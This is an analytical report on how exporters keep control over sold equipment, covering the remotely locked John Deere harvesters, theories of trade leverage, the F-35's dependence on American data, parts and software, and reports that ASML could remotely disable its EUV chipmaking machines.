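# Remote disablement and supplier dependence in exported weapons and chipmaking tools

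## What control can an exporter keep over equipment it has sold?

Supplier dependence is a machine owner's continuing need for data, software, parts, repairs or permission from the seller or the seller's government. It matters most for costly and complicated exports. A fighter jet or a machine that prints circuits onto silicon can stay in service for decades, and few owners can keep one running alone, so the seller keeps some power over it long after delivery. Governments have used that power since at least 1945. Buyers worry about it when they choose weapons, and some researchers now propose similar controls for the chips used to train and run AI models.

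An exporter can keep four kinds of control over equipment it has sold. The fastest, and the subject of much of the public argument, is the kill switch, a built-in means for someone other than the user to stop the equipment within seconds by remote command. The exporter can also let a key or software licence run out, which takes days to months. It can withhold data and software, which makes the equipment less useful over weeks to months. Or it can withhold parts and engineers, so that ordinary wear disables the equipment over months to years. These times are rough, and a buyer with large stocks of parts can extend the last one considerably.

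### From a remote command to a missing spare part

The best-known public example of a remote command involves farm machinery. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, stripped a John Deere dealership there. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya and tracked by GPS to the village of Zakhan Yurt. According to a single anonymous contact in Melitopol, the thieves could not turn the harvesters on when they got there, because someone had locked them remotely.

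Some evidence beyond that contact supports the story. The German broadcaster DW reported that the dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook, and that Väderstad, the Swedish maker of some of the stolen equipment, had commented there that the machines had been "remotely locked". It is less clear who sent the command. The motoring site The Drive (2022) noted that reports did not identify the sender, while Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors*, credited the dealership. A route for such a command does exist. John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* describes one service that sends a machine's location and status over the web and another that lets dealers analyse and clear its fault codes remotely. These are repair tools, so they are weaker evidence than a documented remote lock would be.

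CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could still make money by selling the harvesters for parts. Some experts thought hackers could defeat the software, DW reported, and some American farmers were already running pirated Ukrainian versions of it to escape John Deere's repair restrictions. Doctorow made a point that bears more directly on exports. He argued that the company, or anyone who took over its systems, could do to a lawful owner whatever it did to looters. A foreign air force has reason to fear the same for the equipment it buys.

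Equipment with an expiring key checks for a valid code or licence, and stops or loses some functions when the old one lapses and no new one arrives. The exporter does not have to send a command or reach the machine during a dispute, so this control suits equipment that its users keep off any network, as armed forces often do. The buyer also knows when the key will expire and can plan for it.

Withholding data and software makes equipment less effective more gradually, and the equipment itself may show no fault. The F-35 fighter, for instance, identifies threats using a library of known radars and targets, which becomes outdated as opponents change their equipment. An aircraft with last year's library still flies, but it fights less well. The size of the loss depends on the opponent and how quickly it has changed its radars, so even the owner finds it hard to measure.

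The ability to withhold parts and engineers is the oldest form of control, and probably the most dependable for most equipment. Weapons need parts, repair, software and training to stay usable after delivery, which armed forces call sustainment. Chip factories have similar needs. They rely on service from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest chip patterns, and ASML can reportedly also switch some of these machines off remotely. A buyer who loses support can draw on stocks, strip some machines to keep others going, buy through middlemen or learn to make the parts. These options take money and time, and rarely restore full performance. But losing support takes effect slowly, so the buyer has more time to adapt than after a remote command that works in seconds.

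Exporters usually add legal conditions as well. The buyer promises to use the equipment only for agreed purposes and to ask before reselling it. If the buyer breaks these promises, the exporter cannot have a squadron of jets repossessed. To affect equipment it has already delivered, it has to use its control over commands, keys, data or parts. The promises therefore have little force beyond establishing what would justify a cut-off, meaning a decision by the supplier or its government to withhold some or all of its continuing support.

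### Capability, damage and changed conduct

Debate about these controls tends to conflate three questions: whether the capability exists, whether using it weakens the buyer, and whether it changes what the buyer does. Engineers can answer the first with documents, code or a demonstration. Answering the second requires figures, such as how many aircraft can still fly or how many chips a factory still produces. The evidence for the third is political, and consists of what the supplier asked for and what the buyer's government then decided.

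The Melitopol harvesters show how much the answers can differ. If CNN's contact was right, the stolen machines could be disabled remotely, and the lock made them useless, at least for a time. But the contact described no demand, and the thieves responded by looking for someone to break the lock. The case therefore does not demonstrate leverage, meaning the power to change a buyer's conduct through a cut-off or the threat of one.

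In war, weakening a buyer is easily confused with having leverage over it. If an army halts only because it has run out of shells, the supplier has weakened it without persuading its government to stop. The government may still have the same aims and may resume the offensive as soon as it finds another source of shells. The supplier may be satisfied anyway, since a weaker army can be its whole aim.

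A sound claim that a cut-off had a political effect has to meet four conditions:

- the supplier or its government made a demand;
- it carried out a cut-off, or threatened one;
- the buyer changed its conduct in the direction of the demand;
- no other explanation accounts for the change better.

The last condition is the hardest to establish, because governments that face a cut-off are often also losing a war, short of money, under pressure from other allies or about to lose an election, and any of these might lead to the same decision.

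### Compellence and deterrence

A supplier may want the buyer to do something, such as withdraw from a territory, or not to do something, such as invade it. The economist Thomas Schelling called the first aim compellence and the second deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He thought compellence was harder, largely because of timing. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, and the other side decides whether to trigger it. The side that wants to compel has to act first and usually has to keep up the punishment until the other side complies, so it must be able to withstand the harm to itself for that long.

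Schelling added several practical requirements. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can delay indefinitely, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply. The demand must make clear how much is enough, since "go back" does not specify how far. The target needs a credible assurance that complying will end the pressure and will not lead to a second demand. The supplier must also be able to stop or reverse what it is doing, or the target gains nothing by complying.

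Withholding support, such as spare parts, works much like a blockade, which Schelling compared to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity and lets the tenant leave of his own accord. Nobody gets hurt on the first day, so the other side has to decide what to do next, and there is no single moment when it would have to respond with violence. The supplier can also send the parts later. A remote command would do all its harm at once. If the supplier can undo it, the bargaining can go on, but the shock may provoke the kind of reaction that slow pressure avoids.

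His own example was a cut-off of military supplies. In the spring of 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in north-western Italy, which France hoped to annex. Papers Past's *French in Aosta Valley*, a newspaper item from that June, reported that the 2,000 troops had been refusing to leave for six weeks. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's catalogue, President Truman sent Churchill a telegram on 6 June in which he asked him to approve a press release about the French refusal and threatened to stop military supplies to French troops. The next day Truman wrote to Charles de Gaulle, the head of the French government. De Gaulle replied on 8 June, through his ambassador, promising satisfaction "in so far as that is possible" and saying he was sending a general to Allied headquarters to find a solution (Bonnet (1945), in *The French Ambassador (Bonnet) to President Truman*). On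 11 June, according to a second entry in the Churchill Archives Centre's catalogue, Churchill sent Truman an exchange of telegrams with Field Marshal Alexander, the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, about arrangements for a French withdrawal.

This case clearly meets the first three conditions, but the fourth is more arguable. De Gaulle had other reasons to limit the damage, since Truman was also preparing to make the quarrel public and de Gaulle complained in the same message that Britain was pressing France to withdraw in Syria. The supply threat is still the most likely main cause, because six weeks of requests had achieved nothing, the answer came within a day of Truman's message, and the French army, in Schelling's account, depended absolutely on American supplies. It helped that the demand was small and specific, and that troops could meet it by leaving.

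What followed also shows the difficulty with assurances. In July, Truman was still dealing with a memorandum on lifting the ban on supplies to French troops (*The President to the Secretary of State*, 1945). His new rule let allied governments have American military equipment only for the war against Japan. The rule applied to every ally because the war in Europe was over. Even so, France had given way and did not get the old flow of supplies back.

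### Dependence as a source of power

Schelling wrote about particular threats. The economist Albert Hirschman had already asked, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), how a country comes to be in a position to make them. He argued that trade gives each partner something to lose, and that the partner with less to lose gains power over the other. He had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. These countries sold Germany a large share of their exports, while each accounted for only a small share of German trade. An interruption that merely inconvenienced Germany could have wrecked their economies.

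Hirschman called this the influence effect. It is larger when the weaker partner gains a lot from the trade, and when finding another supplier or customer would be slow and painful. Readers all but ignored the book when it appeared, as the economist Barry Eichengreen recalled in 2026, but it has come back into fashion as governments again use trade for strategic ends. Applying the theory to weapons means looking at how hard the supplier would be to replace, rather than at the sale itself. A country can switch wheat suppliers within a season, but an air force that wants to change its main fighter needs new aircraft, new weapons and retrained crews. The supplier also stands to lose later orders and its reputation with other customers.

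A more recent theory looks at networks rather than pairs of countries. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because businesses gain from using what others already use. Their leading example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A state with authority over such a hub can observe what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

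In their account, a state needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub, as well as having the hub on its territory. The United States, together with its allies, could monitor and restrict financial messaging. On the internet, it could collect enormous amounts of information but lacked the domestic institutions to make its companies cut other states off. Governments that share control of the hubs have to act together.

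Farrell and Newman distinguish their argument from Hirschman's, which concerns ordinary dependence on a single foreign supplier. An air force that relies on one country for its jets is mostly in the situation Hirschman described. Chipmaking tools are closer to a chokepoint, because factories in many countries need machines from the same few companies. One machine can also combine the two effects Farrell and Newman describe, surveillance and denial of use. The stolen harvesters transmitted their position and seem to have been locked by remote command.

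*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A state can have that advantage and still not get what it wants. Farrell and Newman present their two histories as a plausibility probe, and the histories give stronger evidence of how states acquire such advantages than of how often targets give in.

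Farrell and Newman also expect the method to become less effective with use, because states stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them than staying. Washington's move to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think allies may prove a greater danger to American power than rivals, because European governments are the most likely to control hubs or be able to build alternatives. They give oil as an example of a market where the method would hardly work, because it has too many sellers for any one of them to act as a chokepoint.

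### Compliance that leaves no trace

Leverage may work best when it is least visible to outsiders. De Gaulle's message to Truman does not mention supplies. He denied that France had ever intended to oppose American troops by force, praised the good comradeship between the two armies and presented his concession as conciliation. Someone who read only that message would think the two countries had courteously settled a border dispute. Leaders who yield to a threat have good reason to write this way, and a supplier who wants a quick result may be glad to let them.

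Deterrence leaves even less evidence. A government that drops a plan because it fears losing spare parts may never tell the supplier about the plan, so the record contains neither a demand nor a cut-off. According to a lecture outline from UC San Diego, it is hard to know whether deterrence caused a success and easier to know whether compellence did. Hirschman's influence effect raises the same problem more broadly, since a dependent country may adjust its policy for years without receiving a threat.

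A count of known cut-offs therefore probably makes supplier pressure look less effective than it is. A threat that works in private need never lead to a cut-off, and the threats that reach the newspapers are often ones the buyer has already defied. It is also possible to overestimate the supplier's power. A buyer that never attacked its neighbour may never have wanted to, and treating its restraint as proof of the supplier's power makes the claim impossible to disprove. The four conditions guard against this second mistake but exclude some real cases. Archives can reveal a few of those cases, as they did for the Aosta Valley, but governments usually keep such papers closed for decades, and most of the papers on the disputes of the 2020s are still unavailable.

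## Can the United States switch off another country's F-35s?

There is no public evidence that the United States can stop another country's F-35s by remote command. But it could probably ground most of them over months or a few years by withholding parts, repairs and data. Israel has negotiated more independence than any other buyer, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

The F-35 is a single-engine stealth fighter whose main manufacturer is the American company Lockheed Martin. Twenty countries take part in the programme, and the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office manages support for both American and foreign operators. The office's head, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in June that more than 1,300 F-35s were in operation, 832 of them American, according to the transcript, *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026).

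### The rumour of March 2025

The idea that F-35s contain a kill switch spread in early March 2025, just after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. An article on Lockheed Martin's website describes it as an unsubstantiated rumour that seems to have begun on social media before newspapers in Europe and North America reported it. According to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025), some people claimed online that there was a back door hidden in the jet's eight million lines of code, and many others urged Canada to cancel its order.

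On 5 March the Belgian chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, told the newspaper La Dernière Heure that he had no indication that F-35s could be switched off remotely, and that the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". On 7 March the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block its jets by interfering with the electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes both statements and reports that Lockheed Martin emailed journalists on 8 March to point them out. On 18 March the Joint Program Office issued a statement, carried in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’*, that began "There is no kill switch" and promised all operators the support they required.

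These denials are some evidence against a switch, but not proof. Everyone who issued one had a reason to calm the public, and Vansina said only that there was no evidence of a switch. Much of the programme is classified, so outsiders cannot check. But the people who believe in the switch have offered no document, code or incident to support it. A dedicated switch therefore probably does not exist.

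TWZ also raised the possibility that Washington could use the jets' support network to disrupt them. It did not know whether this was feasible, and noted that doing so would breach contracts and could be dangerous for the rest of the fleet. How plausible this is depends on what the network does.

### ALIS and ODIN

The network is the Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS. Crews use it to plan missions, order parts, record repairs and look up technical instructions. Defense News' *Could connectivity failure ground F-35* (2016) describes its three levels. Each squadron's server sends its data to a national server, which stores the country's sovereign data and passes information to a single global server at Lockheed Martin's site in Fort Worth, Texas. The company uses the global server to handle parts orders and study how reliable components are.

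Much of the daily work happens on the squadron's server. According to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (2024), this server processes data from each aircraft to find faults and calculates the remaining life of critical components, particularly in the engine. It also calculates how damage and repairs to a jet's skin have changed its visibility to radar. A squadron can use these functions locally, but they work fully only when the three levels exchange data.

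Officials have disagreed about what would happen if the exchange stopped. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, warned that all data from the American fleet passed through one entry point and one main unit with no backup, and that a failure of either could take the whole fleet offline. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who then ran the programme, said there was "absolutely" no truth in the idea that a lost connection could ground the jets. His office argued that at worst crews would have to track maintenance by hand, as they do for older aircraft.

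General Ellen Pawlikowski, then head of the Air Force's equipment command, compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. She said mechanics can fuel the jet and fit a spare they already have while offline, but they eventually have to enter the repair in ALIS so that the supply chain can replace the part. By her account, a broken connection does harm by disrupting the supply of parts.

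Lockheed Martin said that a squadron could work and store data for about 30 days without reaching its national server, and the Pentagon gave GAO the same figure for the fleet as a whole. The company's figure covers the link between the squadron and that server, which a foreign government would still control at both ends after an American cut-off, so its jets would not necessarily be grounded after 30 days. The government would lose the link from its national server to Texas, and Lockheed Martin gave no time limit for operating without that link.

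In the best public test of offline operation, in August 2023, an American unit disconnected its squadron server and kept four F-35As flying for six flying days with only the rugged laptops that maintainers carry to the aircraft. It then needed three more days to bring its records back into line. DOT&E noted that the unit had time to prepare, that only the unclassified server was off, and that Lockheed Martin's written guidance was useful but incomplete. The test shows that a squadron can fly for about a week without its own server, but it is little evidence of how one would manage a long separation in which no new parts arrive.

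ALIS can also flag a jet as unfit to fly, but the flag does not lock the aircraft. Staff at five bases told GAO that electronic records were often wrong or missing, so ALIS flagged jets that maintainers knew were safe. One commander said his squadron would accept the risk of flying a flagged jet in wartime, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The Aviationist goes further and states that neither ALIS nor its successor connects to the jet's operational controls. That seems right for an aircraft in flight, but the separation is less complete on the ground. DOT&E describes how maintainers plug laptops into the aircraft to control some functions during maintenance, and crews load mission data through the same network. Someone who controlled the network might therefore be able to send the jets faulty data between flights. No public report shows that the United States has prepared to do this,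 and any such weakness would also help its enemies. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, reported that testers had found further cyber weaknesses in the programme during fiscal year 2025, although they completed only three of nine planned cyber tests.

The Pentagon has spent years replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. It once paused work on the software for lack of money, as Air Force Times' *F-35 program office announces a ‘strategic pause’ on new logistics system* reported. In early 2024 squadrons were receiving ODIN computers that still ran ALIS software. The March 2026 report describes the replacement as still under way and recommends that the programme fix security flaws in the old software before moving it to the new system. Lockheed Martin should finish a $47.6 million order for more of this work by December 2026, according to Military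 & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). The new squadron equipment fits in two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, while an old server can weigh more than 800.

ODIN should be easier to move and quicker to use, but it will do little to make a buyer more independent. DOT&E found that ODIN depends on the same squadron, national and global levels. Under the plan, the American government will write the software and so gain more control over the system. That would shift some of a foreign air force's dependence from Lockheed Martin to Washington.

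### Mission data files

Mission data files are the F-35's libraries of known radars and targets. They let the jet identify threats while giving off few signals of its own. Planners also use this information to draw what pilots call the blue line, a route past enemy air defences that makes the jet as hard to detect as possible. An outdated file can weaken the jet's ability to identify targets. It can also make the jet easier to detect, because the route may pass too close to a radar that has moved or changed.

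The files need regular updates, and American facilities are central to producing them. Aircraft record signals in flight, and crews then send the recordings to reprogramming centres in the United States. Engineers there look for changes, decide whether any justify a new file, and if so send one back. Colonel Larry Fenner, who commands the American wing responsible, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this used to happen perhaps once or twice a year (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*). One of his squadrons has since halved the time it takes to produce files for Marine Corps jets.

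Foreign operators get their files through a complex at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* lists three laboratories there:

| Laboratory | Foreign staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada and United Kingdom | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway and Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| All other F-35 countries | None listed | 40 |

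The countries pay the full cost, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and security rules reserve some functions for American citizens. A country such as Belgium or Poland is in a weaker position than Britain because its laboratory has no listed staff from that country who could take their experience home.

Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, renewed the request formally in 2006 and received a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, whom TWZ quotes. Later improvements have remained in the United States. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line* describes a contract worth up to $213.3 million that includes a line for "sovereign" British and Australian reprogramming, with the work due at Eglin and Fort Worth by July 2027. Aronson reported in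 *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* that Italy had completed a mission data file on its own, but it did so as a partner in the Florida complex.

After a cut-off, these countries would keep some trained people and the last file they had received, but they would lose the laboratories where they write and test new files. Replacing the laboratories would be hard. In 2020, DOT&E found that even the main American laboratory lacked the equipment to test mission data fully against realistic threats.

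If updates once came only every six or twelve months, a file a few months old is tolerable in peacetime. In a war, both sides move their radars and change how they use them. Sweetman argues that updates then have to be rapid and frequent, so a file that old could be dangerously out of date.

### Encryption keys

Encryption keys are the least documented part of the dependence. The F-35 carries Mode 5, a coded system that lets friendly forces recognise each other. Such systems generally need new keys at intervals, as do encrypted radios and military GPS receivers. A jet without valid keys could still take off, but friendly air defences might not recognise it and it might be unable to exchange secure messages. Little is public about who issues keys to each foreign operator or how long a set lasts, so it is unclear how quickly withholding new keys would affect a fleet.

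TWZ suggests Washington might also block access to satellite communications, which the jets use to exchange data beyond the horizon. That would be a separate decision from ending F-35 support, and it would probably also affect much of the buyer's other equipment.

### Spare parts, repair and engines

The F-35 is short of parts even for operators in good standing. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time American jets could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, while the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%. At the 2025 rates, an air force with 40 jets and its support still in place would on average have about 18 able to fly at least one mission and ten able to fly all of them.

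Spare parts explain only some of this. Air Force officials also blamed corrosion work and new aircraft that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. Masiello did not dispute GAO's numbers at the June hearing, though he seemed to put the rate for at least one mission at 56%. Foreign fleets may do better than the American one, and he said some countries use certain components for longer. But he also said the programme had built a support system for about 700 to 800 aircraft, while more than 1,300 now depend on it.

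His office wants about $13.7 billion more than the American services had planned to spend through fiscal year 2031, including $7.3 billion for parts and repair materials. Money may not be enough, because a Lockheed Martin study found that suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand for 48 parts. GAO had already found that some of these parts, such as the cockpit canopy, were among the main reasons jets were out of action. The programme expects readiness to get worse before it starts to improve in late 2026 or later.

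Operators draw most of their spares from a shared global pool. Under a 2012 decision, the American government holds title to F-35 parts that are not installed on an aircraft. On its face, this means a foreign air force may not own the spares on its own shelves. It would still have them, though, and Washington might struggle to list them. GAO has found that the Pentagon could not fully account for the parts or say where they all were, although Masiello said a recent physical inventory had made him confident of tracking them. The shortage may also make it easier for the supplier to cut a country off, since other operators are waiting for the parts that country would have received.

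An air force can do only part of the repair work itself. Many components, especially the boxes that hold critical electronics, are sealed because of export controls. When they fail, operators must send them to approved facilities. TWZ reports that users' own countries lack the expertise for this work. Work on the stealth coating also requires specialised equipment. Parts would be very hard to buy through middlemen because they are complex and must meet very fine tolerances.

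Even the United States lacks much of the information it would need to maintain the F-35 without contractors. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, regretted that the Pentagon had not obtained rights to the jet's sustainment data in its original deal, which he said gave the contractor "a perpetual monopoly" (Losey, 2025, *Allvin*). GAO found that American maintainers could not repair some significant corrosion without contractors because they lacked the technical data. A foreign air force would lack the same data and would have no authority over the company that could supply it.

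The engine comes from a different manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, but has a similar supply problem. All 123 F-35 engines the company delivered in 2024 were late. New jets and repairs need parts from the same suppliers, and officials expect demand to grow as older engines reach their mid-life service. An excluded air force could delay that service by flying less, but not indefinitely. Without up-to-date technical data, it would also find it harder to judge how long an engine part would remain safe.

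### How quickly would a fleet decline?

No air force is known to have lost support after its F-35s entered service. Turkey, which the United States removed from the programme in 2019, never took delivery of its jets. Any timetable therefore rests on a few documented facts and much inference. The one below assumes that the United States cuts off all data, parts and repairs at once, and that the buyer has ordinary stocks.

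| Time after the cut-off | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Jets can fly without ALIS, and crews can fit spares they already hold, as Defense News reported. | The number of usable jets hardly changes. |
| One month | Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon gave about 30 days for offline work. DOT&E reported a test of six flying days. | Crews keep more records by hand. More jets wait for parts, and some encryption keys may have expired. |
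| Six months | There is no public test or estimate. Mission data once went this long between updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. | Noticeably fewer jets fly, and crews strip some of them for parts. Mission data may be adequate in peacetime but poor in a war. |
| Two years | There is no public test or estimate. | Few jets fly, or none. Engines and stealth coatings need work that the country cannot do, and the remaining jets are at high risk near modern air defences. |

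The entries for six months and two years could be wrong by a wide margin. A country that flew its jets rarely and had bought extra spares might keep a small force going for longer than two years. One that went to war in the first week would use up its stocks much sooner. Vansina pointed out that spare parts circulate between user countries, so other operators could help, but governments that shared parts with an excluded country would risk their own access to the pool.

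### Is withholding support enough?

Tyler Rogoway, the editor of TWZ, argued in March 2025 that a seller does not need a kill switch, because an exported weapon deteriorates once support stops, and the most advanced weapons deteriorate fastest. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed, telling Breaking Defense that without parts, maintenance and access to American networks the jets would "quickly be hobbled". Without software updates, she said, they could still fly, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. The Swiss ministry's claim that it needs no consent to use its jets is compatible with this, because Switzerland can decide alone to fly them on any given day but needs outside support to keep doing so for years.

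The argument is sound for a long dispute but weaker for a short one. In a two-week war, a well-stocked air force could fly nearly as many sorties after a cut-off as before it, and outdated mission data would probably hurt it more than missing parts. A cut-off would be almost useless for stopping a particular raid. In a two-year dispute, the effect would be much closer to that of a kill switch, although the buyer would have had time to bargain or prepare.

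Some analysts think the focus on the F-35 is misplaced. Justin Bronk, of the British think tank RUSI, accepted that the dependence is real but argued that a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions has a bigger problem than its F-35 data. He estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the jet. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, said some of the dependence is mutual. His example was BAE Systems, a British company that earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26% in Britain. Those figures may support the opposite conclusion, since BAE would also lose its largest market in a rupture.

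Masiello expects almost 800 F-35s to be based in Europe within a few years, fewer than a tenth of them American. The United States relies on those allied jets to defend Europe, so grounding them would also weaken an alliance it leads. This makes the United States less likely to cut off a major ally, but the ally would be no better able to withstand a cut-off.

### Could a buyer "jailbreak" the jet?

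In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested on a BNR Nieuwsradio podcast that a buyer could get round the F-35's software controls. After saying that he should never say this, he claimed that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions so that it accepts other software. Tuinman gave no details, and Trevithick (2026) noted in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* that he may have been speaking figuratively. The remark is weak evidence that the Netherlands, or anyone else, could do it.

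Even if an air force could install its own software, that would solve only a small part of the problem. Trevithick questioned whether an operator could recreate the mission planning data that the American system supplies. The air force would still have to write a good threat library, test it and keep it current, and it would still need a source of canopies and engine parts. Lockheed Martin might sue, and Washington might respond by ending any remaining support, which would soon ground the jets.

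Tuinman said on the same podcast that even without updates, the F-35 in its current state was better than other fighters. That is plausible for the first months after a cut-off, but becomes less so as parts run out and the jets can no longer fly.

### Disputes over data, and Israel's exception

Buyers have worried about the data they send to the United States as well as the data they receive from it. ALIS can show the American military and Lockheed Martin when and where a country's jets fly. According to internal Pentagon documents obtained for *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019), at least two countries, which the documents did not name, had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data altogether unless the Pentagon addressed the problem. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who then ran the programme, said that no partner had ever made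 such a threat to him.

In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract to develop and test a system that lets each country control more tightly what data it sends. Winter said in 2019 that some partners had begun to use it. If the documents are right, buyers had some leverage over their supplier, because the programme needed their money and data. The threats may not have caused the change, since Insinna could not date them precisely and milder complaints might have had the same result. The partners gained more control over outgoing information but still needed American mission data, software and parts.

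According to TWZ, Israel is the only operator with a deal to fly its jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and carry out heavy maintenance by itself. It also has a unique test aircraft to support this work. Its F-35I fleet would therefore probably survive the loss of the American network much better than any other foreign fleet. Israeli engineers could keep adding their own software, and technicians could do repairs for which other air forces have to send aircraft or components away.

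Even under this arrangement, Israel has to get spare parts from outside, although TWZ thinks it has some additional access to them, and its engines come from Pratt & Whitney like everyone else's. The Aviationist describes the Israeli system as fully independent, which seems too strong. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing also lists Israel among the countries that pay for its mission data support and are not allowed to test independently outside the United States. It is not clear how that rule fits with Israel's right to install its own software. Israel may use the Florida complex for some of its data and produce the rest at home. If so, it would lose some of its threat library in a cut-off, as well as its supply of parts.

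## Can ASML disable its chipmaking machines from a distance?

ASML probably can, although the evidence is second-hand. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could stop its most advanced machines remotely, but nobody has publicly explained how. The machines also need so much upkeep that most would probably stop making good chips within months of losing ASML's parts and engineers. A remote command would therefore matter most in the first weeks after someone seized them.

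The machines print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. Its biggest EUV customer is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A TSMC executive quoted in Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) said the company makes 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

### The report of May 2024

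Bloomberg's original article, which the Taipei Times (2024) carried on 22 May, reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two people said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat and that ASML had assured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House and two American departments did not reply.

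This report is better evidence than the F-35 rumour had, because it describes a particular meeting and nobody involved has denied it. But ASML had good reason to reassure a government that licenses its exports, and the sources did not describe a test. Some coverage also overstated the report. Evertiq ran the headline "ASML: we can disable our machines remotely", although the company had refused to discuss the matter publicly.

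On 23 May a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report. Wu answered that "it can be done" and said the operator of any machine connected online can control or stop it remotely. He was describing networked factories in general, so his answer supports the claim that a remote shutdown is technically possible but does not confirm an arrangement with ASML.

ASML has since said more about how it monitors the machines. In the spring of 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China, where ASML is not allowed to sell them. ASML denied it and circulated a document in Washington. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the document lists 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none in China. In it,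 ASML also says that it can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connectivity, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. A few weeks before the dispute became public, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had told Loizos that every machine ASML had shipped was either with a monitored customer or back with the company (*The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, 2026).

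These statements show that data flows from the machines to ASML. ASML might be able to send a stop command over the same connection, but it did not say that it could. When a member of the Dutch parliament asked about the American accusation, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), replied in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies. The cabinet would presumably not disclose any assurance about a remote shut-off either.

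### What nobody has disclosed

How the shut-off would work is the largest gap in the evidence. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) describes it as part of a software update that ASML applies during maintenance. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) cites ASML's statement that its software "steers and controls" its machines through millions of lines of code, and speculates that one of those lines may contain a kill switch. ASML may not need a dedicated kill switch, since a company that can install a machine's software can presumably install a version that stops the machine from running. But if the command has to arrive with an update, whoever holds the factory could decline the update.

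It is also unclear whether the shut-off works without a network connection. Wu's answer applied to machines that are online, and an invader could unplug them or cut Taiwan's external connections. If the shut-off needs a connection, ASML would have to act before troops reached the factory. An expiring key would avoid this problem, but there is no public evidence that EUV machines use one. ASML can detect a lost connection, but this would only alert it that something was wrong.

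So it matters who can give the order, which Bloomberg did not report. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch government are plausible candidates, and the US government would want a say. They might have very little time to decide. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, that China's armed forces aimed to complete a successful invasion in 14 hours. If several governments had to agree first, the order could come too late. But an order given on a false alarm would halt most of the world's production of advanced chips.

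The sources also did not say whether ASML could reverse the shut-off. It could probably undo a software change by restoring the old version. Damage to the optics or the light source would be much harder to repair, and a command that caused it would expose ASML to enormous claims for damages if it were sent by mistake or by a hacker.

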